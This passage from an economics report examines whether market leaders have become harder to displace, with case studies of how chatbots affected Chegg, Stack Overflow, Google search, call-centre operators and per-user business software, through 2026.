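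A company can suffer these losses without leaving the top four. Suppose the four leaders sell $100 billion, $80 billion, $55 billion and $50 billion, and the fifth firm sells $20 billion. The largest firm then uses a new invention to take a quarter of the second firm's sales. The leaders now sell $120 billion, $60 billion, $55 billion and $50 billion. The second firm has lost $20 billion in sales, but the displacement rate is zero and the group's combined share is unchanged.

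Cisco, for example, lost a noticeable amount of business to competitors such as Arista and Huawei but still sold more than half of all Ethernet switches, which connect computers on a local network. Its share of switches fell from about 62 percent in 2013 to 55 percent in 2017, and its share of routers fell from 49 to 44 percent.

Kakhbod and colleagues find this kind of reshuffling at the industry level. More exposed industries did not become more productive on average, but the gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms widened. Differences between broad industries explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in exposure, so a company's industry is a poor guide to its exposure. Larger, older and more profitable firms were slightly more exposed, after controlling for their other characteristics. A lack of new inventions by rivals close to their business therefore does not explain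 why leading firms have kept their positions.

The measure works much better for some industries than for others. Kodak was among the most exposed consumer-goods companies in the years before its 2012 bankruptcy. But retail was among the least exposed industries, even though Kmart and Sears went bankrupt during the period the data cover. Walmart's advantage came largely from how it ran its stores, and little of that appears in patents.

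Average exposure peaked around 2000, declined, and rose again in the mid- to late 2010s. Displacement among leading banks stayed low throughout the 2010s. This is consistent with leading banks having become better at withstanding other firms' inventions, although patents are a poor measure of competition between banks.

### Did the leaders become safer before 2000?

Victor Manuel Bennett, a business scholar writing in 2020, also finds that top firms have become more secure, but he dates the change earlier than Bessen does, with a top firm's chance of staying in the top ranks the following year rising steadily since the 1970s. Bessen and colleagues find the opposite trend before 2000, as did an earlier paper by Bennett and Claudine Gartenberg, which Business Standard quotes as finding that competitive advantage became steadily less durable until about 2000.

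| Study | Measure | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues | Leaders leaving their industry's top four | Rose from 1970 | Roughly halved |
| Bennett and Gartenberg | Turnover among the biggest corporations | Rose | Fell to 1970s levels |
| Bennett | Chance of staying in the top ranks for another year | Rose | Kept rising |
| Bennett | Whether a good year predicts another good year | Peaked in the mid-1980s, then fell | Recovered |

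The studies rank different groups of firms over different periods, which may explain some of the conflict between them. A company can stay among the country's 500 largest for decades after losing the lead in its industry, as Sears did. All four measures show that successful firms became more secure after 2000, so that finding is much firmer than any claim about the preceding thirty years.

Bennett also found that firms in the lower ranks changed places more often, so a start-up may be in more danger from other start-ups than from the market leader. He doubts that intellectual property and similar assets explain the trend, and considers technology or better matching of managers to firms more promising explanations. He allows that Bessen's explanation could be right but does not confirm it.

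### Secure leaders and new ideas

ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* objects to treating low turnover as a sign of harm. It responds to a report in which the Economic Innovation Group, another research organisation, argued that leaders hoard patents and slow the spread of knowledge. ITIF says leaders are harder to replace because they invest more in software and research and have become more productive, which is close to Bessen's own explanation. The disagreement is mostly about whether customers gain more from the leaders' efficiency than they lose when a promising challenger cannot grow.

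ITIF also calculates that the average market share of an industry's top four firms rose only from 34.3 percent in 2002 to 35.3 percent in 2017. It uses narrow industry definitions because a broad category can combine sellers of sofas and blenders, which do not compete. Bessen reports increases of 4 to 5 percent in most sectors since the 1980s. ITIF's figure gives good reason to doubt that a few companies have taken over most markets. It is also consistent with the fall in displacement, because the same four firms can hold 35 percent of a market year after year.

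Evidence from patents gives ITIF some support. Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, count patents that combine two kinds of technology for the first time. In 1994, for example, Citibank applied to patent a system for buying electronic goods anonymously. The largest firms' share of such novel patents fell from 1980 until about 2000 and then rose, reaching its highest level by the mid-2010s. Since 2001, the largest firms' novel patents have also led to more follow-on inventions than smaller firms' novel patents have. Other companies make about the same share of the follow-on inventions in both cases.

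Large firms therefore became more inventive in the same years that they became harder to displace. This is evidence against the idea that secure leaders stop experimenting, but challengers still need customers, data and systems to sell their own inventions widely. Bessen's preferred remedy is to give challengers access to the leaders' systems. Amazon did this voluntarily when it began renting out its computing infrastructure as Amazon Web Services, which let start-ups use advanced equipment without building their own data centres.

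## Homework help, programming answers and web search since ChatGPT

Chatbots can replace the answers that three well-known internet services supply, though they cannot replace products such as bank loans or groceries. Chegg sells answers to students, Stack Overflow collects them from volunteer programmers, and Google finds web pages that contain them and sells advertisements beside the results.

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chegg has lost almost three-quarters of its quarterly revenue, and programmers have nearly stopped posting new questions on Stack Overflow. Google's search revenue has grown by more than a third over the same period.

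### Chegg before ChatGPT

Chegg started by renting out textbooks. It later charged students up to $19.95 a month for worked solutions to textbook problems and help from experts. Many students used it to cheat. Plagiarism Today's *The Inevitable Collapse of Chegg* (2024) describes interviews with 52 users, 48 of whom had used it to cheat.

Chegg was in trouble a year before ChatGPT. It lowered its revenue forecast because far fewer students had enrolled that term (Ebrahim, 2021, *Chegg Cuts Revenue Guidance as Enrollments Fall; Shares Slump*). Its shares fell 48.8 percent to $32.12, according to *Chegg, Inc*, Glancy Law's notice to investors who might join a lawsuit. At that price, Chegg's roughly 135 million shares were worth a little over $4 billion.

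Chegg's market value fell from $14 billion in February 2021 to $191 million in November 2024, but about 70 percent of that loss came before ChatGPT existed. Investors had paid a very high price for a company that was growing quickly while students were stuck at home. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg* cites the whole fall when it calls Chegg the biggest loser from generative AI so far.

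Chegg's main business, online services, was still growing in 2022. Chegg (2023) reported that services revenue rose 10 percent that year, though six of those ten points came from Busuu, a language-learning company it had just bought. Total revenue fell 1 percent to $766.9 million, largely because the company was giving up its textbook business. Chegg's *Q3 22 Earnings Release* (2022) shows that in the last full quarter before ChatGPT, services revenue rose 8 percent and total revenue fell 4 percent.

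In February 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that advances in AI would benefit the company. Chegg forecast revenue of $745 million to $760 million for the year.

### How Chegg lost its new customers

Three months later Chegg withdrew the forecast. Rosensweig said that students' interest in ChatGPT had jumped in March and that it was now reducing the number of new customers. Fortune (2023) reported that the shares lost over 49 percent in a day. Rosensweig also said that existing subscribers were staying at very high rates, according to Fierce Network's *Chegg Announces 1Q Results, Impact of ChatGPT on Future Business*.

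Chegg could not rely on loyal subscribers for long, because students graduate. Suppose a service has 4 million subscribers, a million in each of four college years. If only 400,000 new students join each year, it has 2.8 million subscribers after two years and 1.6 million after four, even if nobody cancels before graduating.

The table combines figures from several annual results, including Chegg (2022) for 2021 and Chegg (2025) for 2024. Subscriber counts are for the last quarter of each year. Chegg also published a larger full-year count, 8.2 million for 2022.

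| Year | Revenue | Change from previous year | Subscribers, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $776.3 million | +20% | 4.6 million |
| 2022 | $766.9 million | −1% | 5.0 million |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | About 4.6 million |
| 2024 | $617.6 million | −14% | 3.6 million |

Chegg's subscriber count fell 28 percent in two years, a decline that a slight change in its definition of a subscriber in 2023 cannot explain. Revenue then fell much faster, by about 39 percent in 2025, to roughly $377 million.

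Net income overstates the early damage to Chegg. Plagiarism Today cites a fall from $266 million in 2022 to $18.2 million in 2023, but nearly all of the 2022 figure came from a one-off tax benefit and a gain on buying back debt at a discount. Chegg's preferred measure of operating profit, which excludes such items, fell by only about an eighth.

### Google's part in Chegg's decline

Chegg also blames Google. Students often found the site by searching for a homework question, and in May 2024 Google began placing AI-written answers above its ordinary results for American users. Chegg sued Google in 2025, arguing that these answers had cut its traffic and sales, according to Value the Markets' *Chegg Cuts Workforce Amid AI Challenges*.

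The finance chief, David Longo, said in Chegg (2025) that lower traffic reduced both new subscriptions and advertising revenue. Chegg's revenue fell faster after Google introduced its summaries. But chatbots were improving and gaining users in the same months, and students could ask ChatGPT instead of searching Google. The company's accounts cannot separate the two causes, and Chegg had a legal interest in stressing Google's part.

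Chegg's revenue was $46.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 40 percent from a year earlier and 72 percent from the same quarter of 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Revenue from academic services, which include homework help, halved from a year earlier to $30 million. Revenue from courses in job skills and languages fell 6 percent to $16.4 million.

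Chegg cut 441 jobs in June 2024, nearly a quarter of its staff, which implies it had employed 1,800 to 1,900 people. Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators, lists 595 employees at the end of 2025, after two more rounds of cuts that year removed about 640 jobs. In November 2026 the shares traded at $0.68 and the company was worth $74.4 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026).

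Rosensweig now wants Chegg to be an "employability company" that helps students find internships and jobs. Chegg (2026) describes plans for software that will write application letters, fill in forms and contact former students on a user's behalf. The company had paid off its convertible debt by September 2026, which gives it time to try. But general-purpose chatbots can also write application letters, so the new business may face the same competitors as the old one.

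Chegg owned more than a hundred million pieces of learning material, but they protected the company far less than catalogues of recordings protected record companies. This is because a student with a chemistry problem will accept any correct solution, while a listener wants a particular recording.

### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow, founded in 2008, lets programmers ask and answer technical questions for free. Users vote on the answers, and volunteers close unclear or duplicate questions. The number of new questions fell from a peak of more than 200,000 a month in early 2014 to about 108,600 in November 2022. The decline was partly due to the site's success, since a programmer with a common problem could usually find an existing answer. Newcomers also complained about how readily volunteers closed their questions.

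Chatbots replied immediately and did not reject questions as duplicates. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release because users were posting many that looked plausible but were often wrong. The ban protected the quality of the site's answers but could not stop people from taking their questions elsewhere.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. These sites serve as a comparison group, as in the Craigslist research, and indicate what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT.

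The three researchers estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by 25 percent within six months. They consider this a lower bound because some programmers in Russia and China also found ways to use ChatGPT, which would have reduced posts on the comparison sites too. The fall was larger for the most popular programming languages, for which models had the most training examples. Users' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, and experienced members reduced their posting about as much as beginners did, so ChatGPT was replacing useful contributions as well as repetitive questions.

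Another comparison suggests that more conversation among users might have protected Stack Overflow. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, a general discussion site. They attribute the difference to people going to Reddit partly for company and conversation. Stack Overflow had deliberately discouraged chat so that readers could find answers quickly, which made it easier for a machine to replace.

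By December 2024 the monthly number of new questions was less than a quarter of its November 2022 level. In December 2025 it was about 3,900, down 96 percent from November 2022. Monthly counts vary a little depending on when they are measured, because the site later deletes some questions, but not enough to change the overall trend.

These later figures have no comparison group, so they cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect as the 2024 study did. Still, the earlier decline explains only part of the fall. If questions had kept falling by a fairly steep 20 percent a year after November 2022, there would have been about 55,000 in December 2025, about fourteen times the actual number. Coding assistants built into programmers' editing software probably account for much of the rest of the fall.

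### Selling answers to AI companies

The company behind Stack Overflow has done better than its public site. Prosus, a Dutch investment group, bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021. Stack Overflow cut 28 percent of its staff in October 2023, but its revenue grew to about $115 million in the year to March 2025. Its annual loss shrank from $84 million to $22 million over two years.

Much of that revenue comes from businesses that use private versions of the question-and-answer software to store their own technical knowledge. In 2024 the company also agreed to supply data to Google and OpenAI. Some members protested the OpenAI agreement by deleting or defacing their answers, and moderators restored the answers and suspended accounts.

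Data sales depend on an ageing archive, which contains little about tools that appear after programmers stop posting. AI companies had also already trained models on copies of it. The public posts carry a licence that lets others reuse them if they give credit and share the result on the same terms, so the company cannot withhold them. It can still sell convenience, fresh data and legal certainty, which have some value to a large buyer. Its business software is probably the safer source of income, because customers' private notes are not on the public web for models to train on.

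### Why AI answers threatened search advertising

Google was an incumbent with a lot to lose. It earns most of its search revenue when users click on advertisements, and a complete answer at the top of the page gives them less reason to click on anything.

Most searches, such as one for the capital of Mongolia, have little advertising value, but a search comparing car insurance may be worth several dollars to an advertiser. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 Google searches are about purchases and earn the company an average of 20 cents each, or $40 in total, and the other 800 earn nothing. If AI answers reduce clicks on advertisements by a quarter, Google loses $10. If it offers no AI answers and 30 percent of shoppers move to a chatbot, it loses $12. Google would then lose less by offering AI answers, although it was hard to know in 2023 how many users would leave without them.

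AI answers also cost more to produce than a list of links, and mistakes were more embarrassing for Google than for a start-up. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, but the company had not released its own chatbots to the general public. It announced one called Bard in February 2023. A promotional example contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. IBM had similar trouble with its PCjr.

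Google nevertheless put the technology into its main product. In May 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, the summaries Chegg complains about, in the United States. A year later it offered all American users AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation. Google could show AI Overviews first on questions that carried few advertisements, and learn how people used them without losing much revenue. Its executives have told investors that searches with AI Overviews earn money at about the same rate as other searches, though Alphabet does not report that revenue separately.

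### Search revenue and market share

Alphabet's revenue from search and related advertising was $162.5 billion in 2022, $175.0 billion in 2023, $198.1 billion in 2024 and $224.5 billion in 2025. It rose 38 percent in three years, or about a quarter after inflation. This growth rules out a collapse like Chegg's but not a slower loss of position. AT&T's long-distance revenue grew for years while the company lost market share, and search revenue can rise if advertisers pay more for each click even as users leave.

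Market share is a less useful measure than usual here because it leaves out questions that people ask ChatGPT instead of a search engine. StatCounter, which measures the visits that search engines send to a large sample of websites, put Google's worldwide share slightly below 90 percent in late 2024, for the first time since 2015, and close to 90 percent through 2025. Google could keep 90 percent of web search while people made fewer searches, just as a minicomputer maker could keep its share of a shrinking minicomputer market.

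In mid-2025, ChatGPT was receiving roughly 4 percent as many requests for information as Google was receiving searches. Google said that March that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. By July, ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 24 percent of messages as requests for information, up from 14 percent a year earlier, which makes about 600 million a day. The proportion is probably higher now, and it may understate the threat to Google because one message can replace several searches.

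OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Gemini's weekly total must be lower than its monthly one, possibly by a lot. For example, an app that 400 people use every week and another 600 use once a month has 1,000 monthly users but only about 550 in a typical week. The two figures also differ in scope, since OpenAI's covers all its users, while Alphabet's covers only the Gemini app and not AI answers in ordinary Google searches. Many people use both companies' products and appear in both counts.

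### The antitrust remedies

The American government sued Google over its search business in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused, and he let Google keep paying for default placement. He barred exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He later limited default agreements to one year. In his reasoning, he gave considerable weight to generative AI, which he thought had brought search its first serious competition in years. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

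The arrival of ChatGPT helped Google keep its browser and most of its distribution. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Gemini models in a new version of its assistant, Siri, which gave Google another route to iPhone users. The antitrust remedies may still help challengers, since a new search or AI company can now bid for default placement every year and may gain access to data it could not collect itself. The remedies came too late to affect Google's search revenue growth up to 2025.

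### Publishers' lost visits

Google adapted by adding AI summaries to its search results, which took some visits away from the websites it summarises. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

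This comparison overstates the effect if summaries appear mainly on questions with short answers, because those searches produced fewer clicks even before AI. Only 18 percent of the searches in the study produced a summary, so if summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced total clicks to websites by 7 or 8 percent. Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, found a similar decline that spring, when its members' visits from Google were down by a median of 10 percent from a year earlier.

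Visits to news sites from Google search fell by 33 percent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States, according to data the Reuters Institute published from the traffic-measurement company Chartbeat. The data cover more than 2,500 news sites and are the broadest figures, but the starting month included an American presidential election, which must have raised news traffic. They also don't separate the effect of AI summaries from that of other changes at Google. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, said in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable, but she didn't publish numbers. Her statement and the Chartbeat figures could both be accurate if users had moved from news sites to forums and video.

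The loss of visitors matters most to sites that depend on advertising to casual readers. Newspapers had already lost most of their advertising before AI answers arrived, and those with many subscribers depend less on Google. Publishers also can't easily opt out. For a long time, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by limiting what Google showed of them in ordinary results, which also reduces visits.

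### Three years to lose half, or not at all

| Service | Measure | Around November 2022 | Later level | Change | Years since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Quarterly revenue | $164.7 million | $46.5 million | −72% | 3.8 |
| Stack Overflow | New questions a month | About 108,600 | About 3,900 | −96% | 3.1 |
| Google | Yearly search revenue | $162.5 billion | $224.5 billion | +38% | 3.1 |

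Chegg's revenue fell by more than half within three years of ChatGPT's release, whereas AT&T took more than a decade after the 1984 break-up to lose half its share of long-distance revenue. Stack Overflow lost questions even faster than Chegg lost revenue, partly because users decide each time whether to ask a question, while a subscription continues until somebody cancels it. Chegg and Stack Overflow are two of the worst-hit services, however, and a typical question-answering company has probably lost less.

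Their users lost almost nothing by leaving. A student or programmer only had to open another web page, whereas a bank replacing its mainframe had to rewrite its programs. ChatGPT's basic version was also free, so Chegg could not win these customers back by cutting its price. Both companies added AI to their products, but this helped little because they relied partly on models from OpenAI and other suppliers that also offered answers directly to the public.

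Google's users could leave just as easily, but the company had its own models and chips. It could put AI answers in front of billions of people who already used its search engine, browser or Android phones. It was also profitable enough to provide expensive AI answers for years before knowing how much they would earn.

Google still has to defend the searches whose advertising pays for the rest. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, so it now competes with Google for advertisers as well as users. Google could lose many factual searches without losing much revenue, but its revenue would fall quickly if people began using another company's chatbot to choose insurance, hotels and shoes.

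## Call centres and business software under AI

Companies that buy telephone support or business software can't leave a supplier as easily as Chegg's users, who only had to open another web page. They sign contracts for a year or more, connect the supplier's systems to their own, and remain liable for mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers.

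Call-centre companies have so far lost little revenue to AI, and the leading business software companies were still growing in 2026. Investors nevertheless drove down the share prices of both.

### Fewer agents worldwide, more in the Philippines

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest year-on-year fall is the steepest. The decline since the peak averages about 2 percent a year.

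The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison doesn't show whether chatbots or other changes in customer service, such as better self-service apps, were responsible.

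The Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, shows the opposite trend. Its contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). The industry's association thinks AI is helping (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

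Both sets of figures can be right if work is moving to cheaper countries. Suppose an American company replaces 100 agents at home with 85 in Manila and uses software for the remaining calls. The Philippines gains 85 jobs even though the worldwide total falls by 15. If an outsourcing firm employs all these agents and charges $30 an hour for an American and $12 for a Filipino, its hourly revenue from this client falls by about two-thirds, from $3,000 to $1,020, although it keeps most of the work.

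AI may be speeding up the move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps with language. For example, an early translation feature on eBay raised exports through the site by 17.5 percent.

The Philippine industry has cut its 2028 employment target for all outsourced office work from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan calculates that the old target needed growth of 9.6 percent a year and the new one needs about 4 percent, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. He also points to proposals in Washington to keep call centres in the United States, which could discourage clients from expanding abroad even before they become law. A slowdown in the Philippine industry would therefore be weak evidence about AI's effect.

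### Revenue and margins at TP and Concentrix

TP, the French company formerly called Teleperformance, and its American rival Concentrix are two of the largest call-centre operators. Each bought a big competitor in 2023.

| | TP | Concentrix |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | July–September 2026 | June–August 2026 |
| Revenue | €2.53 billion | $2.45 billion |
| Change from a year earlier | −1.2%, like for like | −1.2% |
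| Adjusted profit margin | About 14.6% (full-year target) | 14.8% |

The margins are not comparable with each other, because TP deducts depreciation of its equipment and Concentrix does not.

TP's weakest business was content moderation, which it calls Trust & Safety. Without it, revenue would have grown by 2.0 percent, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d’affaires 2026* (2026). If moderation had supplied a tenth of the previous year's revenue, it must have shrunk by about 30 percent to explain the difference between that figure and the actual change in revenue. Customer service grew slightly, and back-office work grew by more than 10 percent. TP had forecast total revenue growth of 0 to 2 percent for 2026. It now expects a fall of 1.5 to 2.5 percent but has kept its margin target, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de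 ses ventes* (2026).

Concentrix's adjusted margin fell from 16.3 percent in the summer of 2024 to 14.5 percent a year later, according to Concentrix (2025). It recovered slightly in 2026, which the company credits partly to automation. StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) also gives an unadjusted operating margin of −37.1 percent for the summer of 2026. That implies a quarterly loss of about $900 million, which probably reflects a write-down of goodwill, the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought. Concentrix had already taken such a write-down in late 2025, but in May 2026 it still carried $3.65 billion of goodwill, more than twice its market value in September.

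### Whether clients leave or pay less

The best-documented change is that clients pay less for the same work. Both companies named faster offshoring as a reason for their weak revenue. Concentrix told investors that it moved 4 percent of its onshore business to offshore centres in 2025 and had to pay for duplicate operations during the move, according to StatementDog's *Concentrix Corp (CNXC) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Concentrix (2026) reported that revenue rose 1.9 percent in the spring of 2026, while gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the service, fell 3 percent.

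Some of the pressure has little to do with AI. Concentrix's chief executive, Chris Caldwell, said that clients in financial difficulty were trimming their spending, but that tight budgets also increased demand for automation (The Manila Times, 2026).

AI can also cut an outsourcing firm's revenue by making its own staff faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour, so the same number of issues takes 13 percent fewer hours. If the client pays by the hour, it keeps the saving and the outsourcing firm loses 13 percent of its revenue. If the client pays for each issue resolved, the firm keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower price. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

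Some evidence suggests that clients are taking work away altogether. Concentrix said that its "hyperscale" clients, the largest cloud and internet companies, were reducing support contracts. Its revenue from technology and consumer electronics companies fell 6 percent in the spring of 2026, while revenue from banks and insurers rose 13 percent. The fall in technology revenue is roughly what one would expect, since technology companies can build their own AI agents most easily. But revenue from healthcare clients fell 14 percent, although they face at least as many rules as banks do. According to the LessWrong post *where will call center workers go*, many of the largest companies with their own call centres are running pilots directly with AI laboratories.

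Few clients seem to have switched entirely to a new supplier. More than 90 percent of Concentrix's 100 largest clients have bought additional services from it since early 2023. Sierra, one of the best-known start-ups selling AI support agents, reached annualised revenue of $100 million in November 2025, about 1 percent of Concentrix's.

As with Craigslist, the newcomer's revenue understates the threat to established companies. According to the LessWrong post, a call with a human costs $2 to $10, while one with an AI agent costs pennies. If a start-up charges $1 for a call that used to cost $5, its $100 million of revenue replaces $500 million of human work.

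### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Outside suppliers employed most of Klarna's support agents, so those suppliers stood to lose the business.

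In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Klarna and Ford among the companies that reversed course.

Klarna only partly reversed its automation of customer service. It brought people back for the conversations its AI assistant handled badly and left most of the routine work automated. In November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the new hiring, and had saved $60 million. These are the company's own estimates, and it had promoted itself to investors as a leader in AI, but the conclusion holds even if they are somewhat high.

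### Paying for software by the user

Most business software companies charge by the user, or "seat". A company with 1,000 salespeople might pay $150 a month for each of them to use a customer database, or $1.8 million a year. This suited sellers because their revenue grew whenever their customers hired.

AI agents threaten per-user software pricing in two ways. First, if 700 salespeople with AI can do the work of 1,000, the customer needs 30 percent fewer licences, and the software company would have to raise its price per user by 43 percent to make up the loss. Second, an agent does not necessarily need its own licence, even though agents may use the database more heavily than the departed staff did.

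Software companies have responded by charging for the work their AI agents do. Salesforce, the largest seller of customer databases, launched its Agentforce product in 2024 at $2 a conversation. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each problem its agent resolves. This pricing protects sellers when their customers cut staff, but it exposes them to competition from anyone whose agent can do the same job. Sellers also pay a fee for the underlying model with each conversation, whereas an extra human user costs them very little.

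A software company can also restrict what data outside agents can access. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its messaging service, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk for their own AI search tools. The customer's accumulated records are a complementary asset, and control over access to them may prove more valuable than the interface employees use.

### Building instead of buying

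The second threat is that customers will write their own software. Suppose the company paying $1.8 million a year would need ten programmers, at $200,000 each, to build and maintain a replacement. That would cost $2 million a year, so buying is cheaper. If coding agents let five programmers do the job, the cost of building falls to $1 million, and even a company that never builds a replacement can use that figure to bargain for a discount.

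Besides paying programmers, the buyer would have to move years of records, reconnect every other system that uses them, satisfy auditors and fix the software when it fails. A specialist spreads those costs over thousands of customers. Small tools used by one department are therefore easier to replace than payroll or accounting software.

In 2024 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce and would drop Workday, which sells personnel software. Many people took this to mean that AI had written replacements for both. He explained in March 2025 that Klarna had not replaced its software with a language model, but had gathered scattered data into its own systems and was still buying software from other suppliers. So Salesforce lost a customer, but some of the work went to competing products.

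Bessen documents that large firms were writing software for their own use long before AI made programming cheaper. Cheaper programming gives smaller firms the same option, but the leading firms Bessen describes owed their advantage to data and organisation as well as code.

### The share falls of 2026

Shares in software companies had been weak since the autumn of 2025. They dropped abruptly at the end of January 2026.

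| Date in 2026 | What happened | Approximate fall in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | SAP and ServiceNow published results that disappointed investors | SAP 16%, ServiceNow 10% |
| 3 February | Investors reacted to Anthropic's new add-ons for office work, including one for lawyers | LegalZoom 20%, Thomson Reuters 16%, Salesforce 7% |
| 23 February | Anthropic described using its AI to modernise COBOL, an old language common on mainframes | IBM 13% |
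| 23 April | ServiceNow reported results and blamed conflict in the Middle East for delayed contracts | ServiceNow 18% |
| 14 July | IBM published weak preliminary results | IBM 25% |

Reuters calculated that the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost about $830 billion of market value in the week to 4 February.

The legal add-on was modest, mainly a set of instructions that helped Anthropic's Claude review contracts and draft routine documents. It could not by itself have cost Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, a sixth of its future profits. Investors more likely reacted because a model supplier had begun selling finished tools to the same buyers.

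IBM's fall in February followed a similar logic. If AI makes it cheap to rewrite mainframe programs, it weakens the protection that helped IBM survive the 1990s. IBM's much larger fall in July had a different trigger. Its managers said customers were moving money from software to data-centre equipment. AI can therefore hurt a software company by diverting its customers' spending, even if nobody replaces its product.

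### Sales at the same companies

Salesforce's shares had lost more than a quarter of their value since New Year when it reported its results on 25 February. Revenue for the year to January was $41.5 billion, up 10 percent. The company forecast growth of 10 to 11 percent for the following year, with about three points coming from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Each year it was losing customers who accounted for roughly 8 percent of its revenue, about the same as before.

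ServiceNow, whose software manages companies' internal requests and repairs, increased its subscription revenue by about 22 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but its shares fell 18 percent in response to the quarter's results. IBM's software revenue rose 8 percent in the third quarter.

None of this looks like what happened to Chegg. But it is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because many business customers sign contracts for several years and cannot reduce their licences until those contracts end. ServiceNow had reported in January that customers renewed 98 percent of the business due for renewal, measured by value, but its formula ignores changes in price and in the number of users. A customer that renewed with half as many users would count as fully renewed, so this measure would not capture the first of the two threats.

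Meanwhile, the AI companies were growing far faster. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, reported annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April. It added $21 billion in a little over three months, while Salesforce took about 22 years to reach that amount.

Most of this money was not diverted from Salesforce, whose sales kept rising. Much of it paid for programming help, and some came from software companies, including Salesforce, which builds Anthropic's models into its products. The AI companies could still be taking a growing share of businesses' total software spending.

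### What a fall in share price can show

A share price reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to make, and most of that profit lies years ahead. In a standard formula, a company that will earn profit *D* next year, growing at a rate *g* for ever, is worth

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*),

where *r* is the yearly return that investors require. If *D* is $1 billion, *r* is 9 percent and *g* is 5 percent, the company is worth $25 billion. If investors lower their growth estimate to 3 percent, its value drops to $16.7 billion. The shares lose a third of their value although next year's profit is unchanged.

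In the first case, the first five years' profits supply only about 17 percent of the value, so investors could still be right after a few good quarters, and a crash in the share price does not prove that customers are leaving. The same one-third fall could also mean that investors see a one-in-three chance of ruin, or that they had paid too much before.

A fall in share price is more informative when it follows bad sales figures. TP's shares lost almost 16 percent on 6 November, the day after the company lowered its revenue forecast (ABC Bourse, *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre*, 2026). Investors were responding partly to business the company had already lost.

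### Did investors foresee the computer in 1973?

Hobijn and Jovanovic's explanation of the stock market's long slump in the 1970s is the best-known argument for taking such falls seriously. It assumes that investors understood by early 1973 that information technology would transform business, that established firms resisted it, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to force out inefficient managers until the 1980s.

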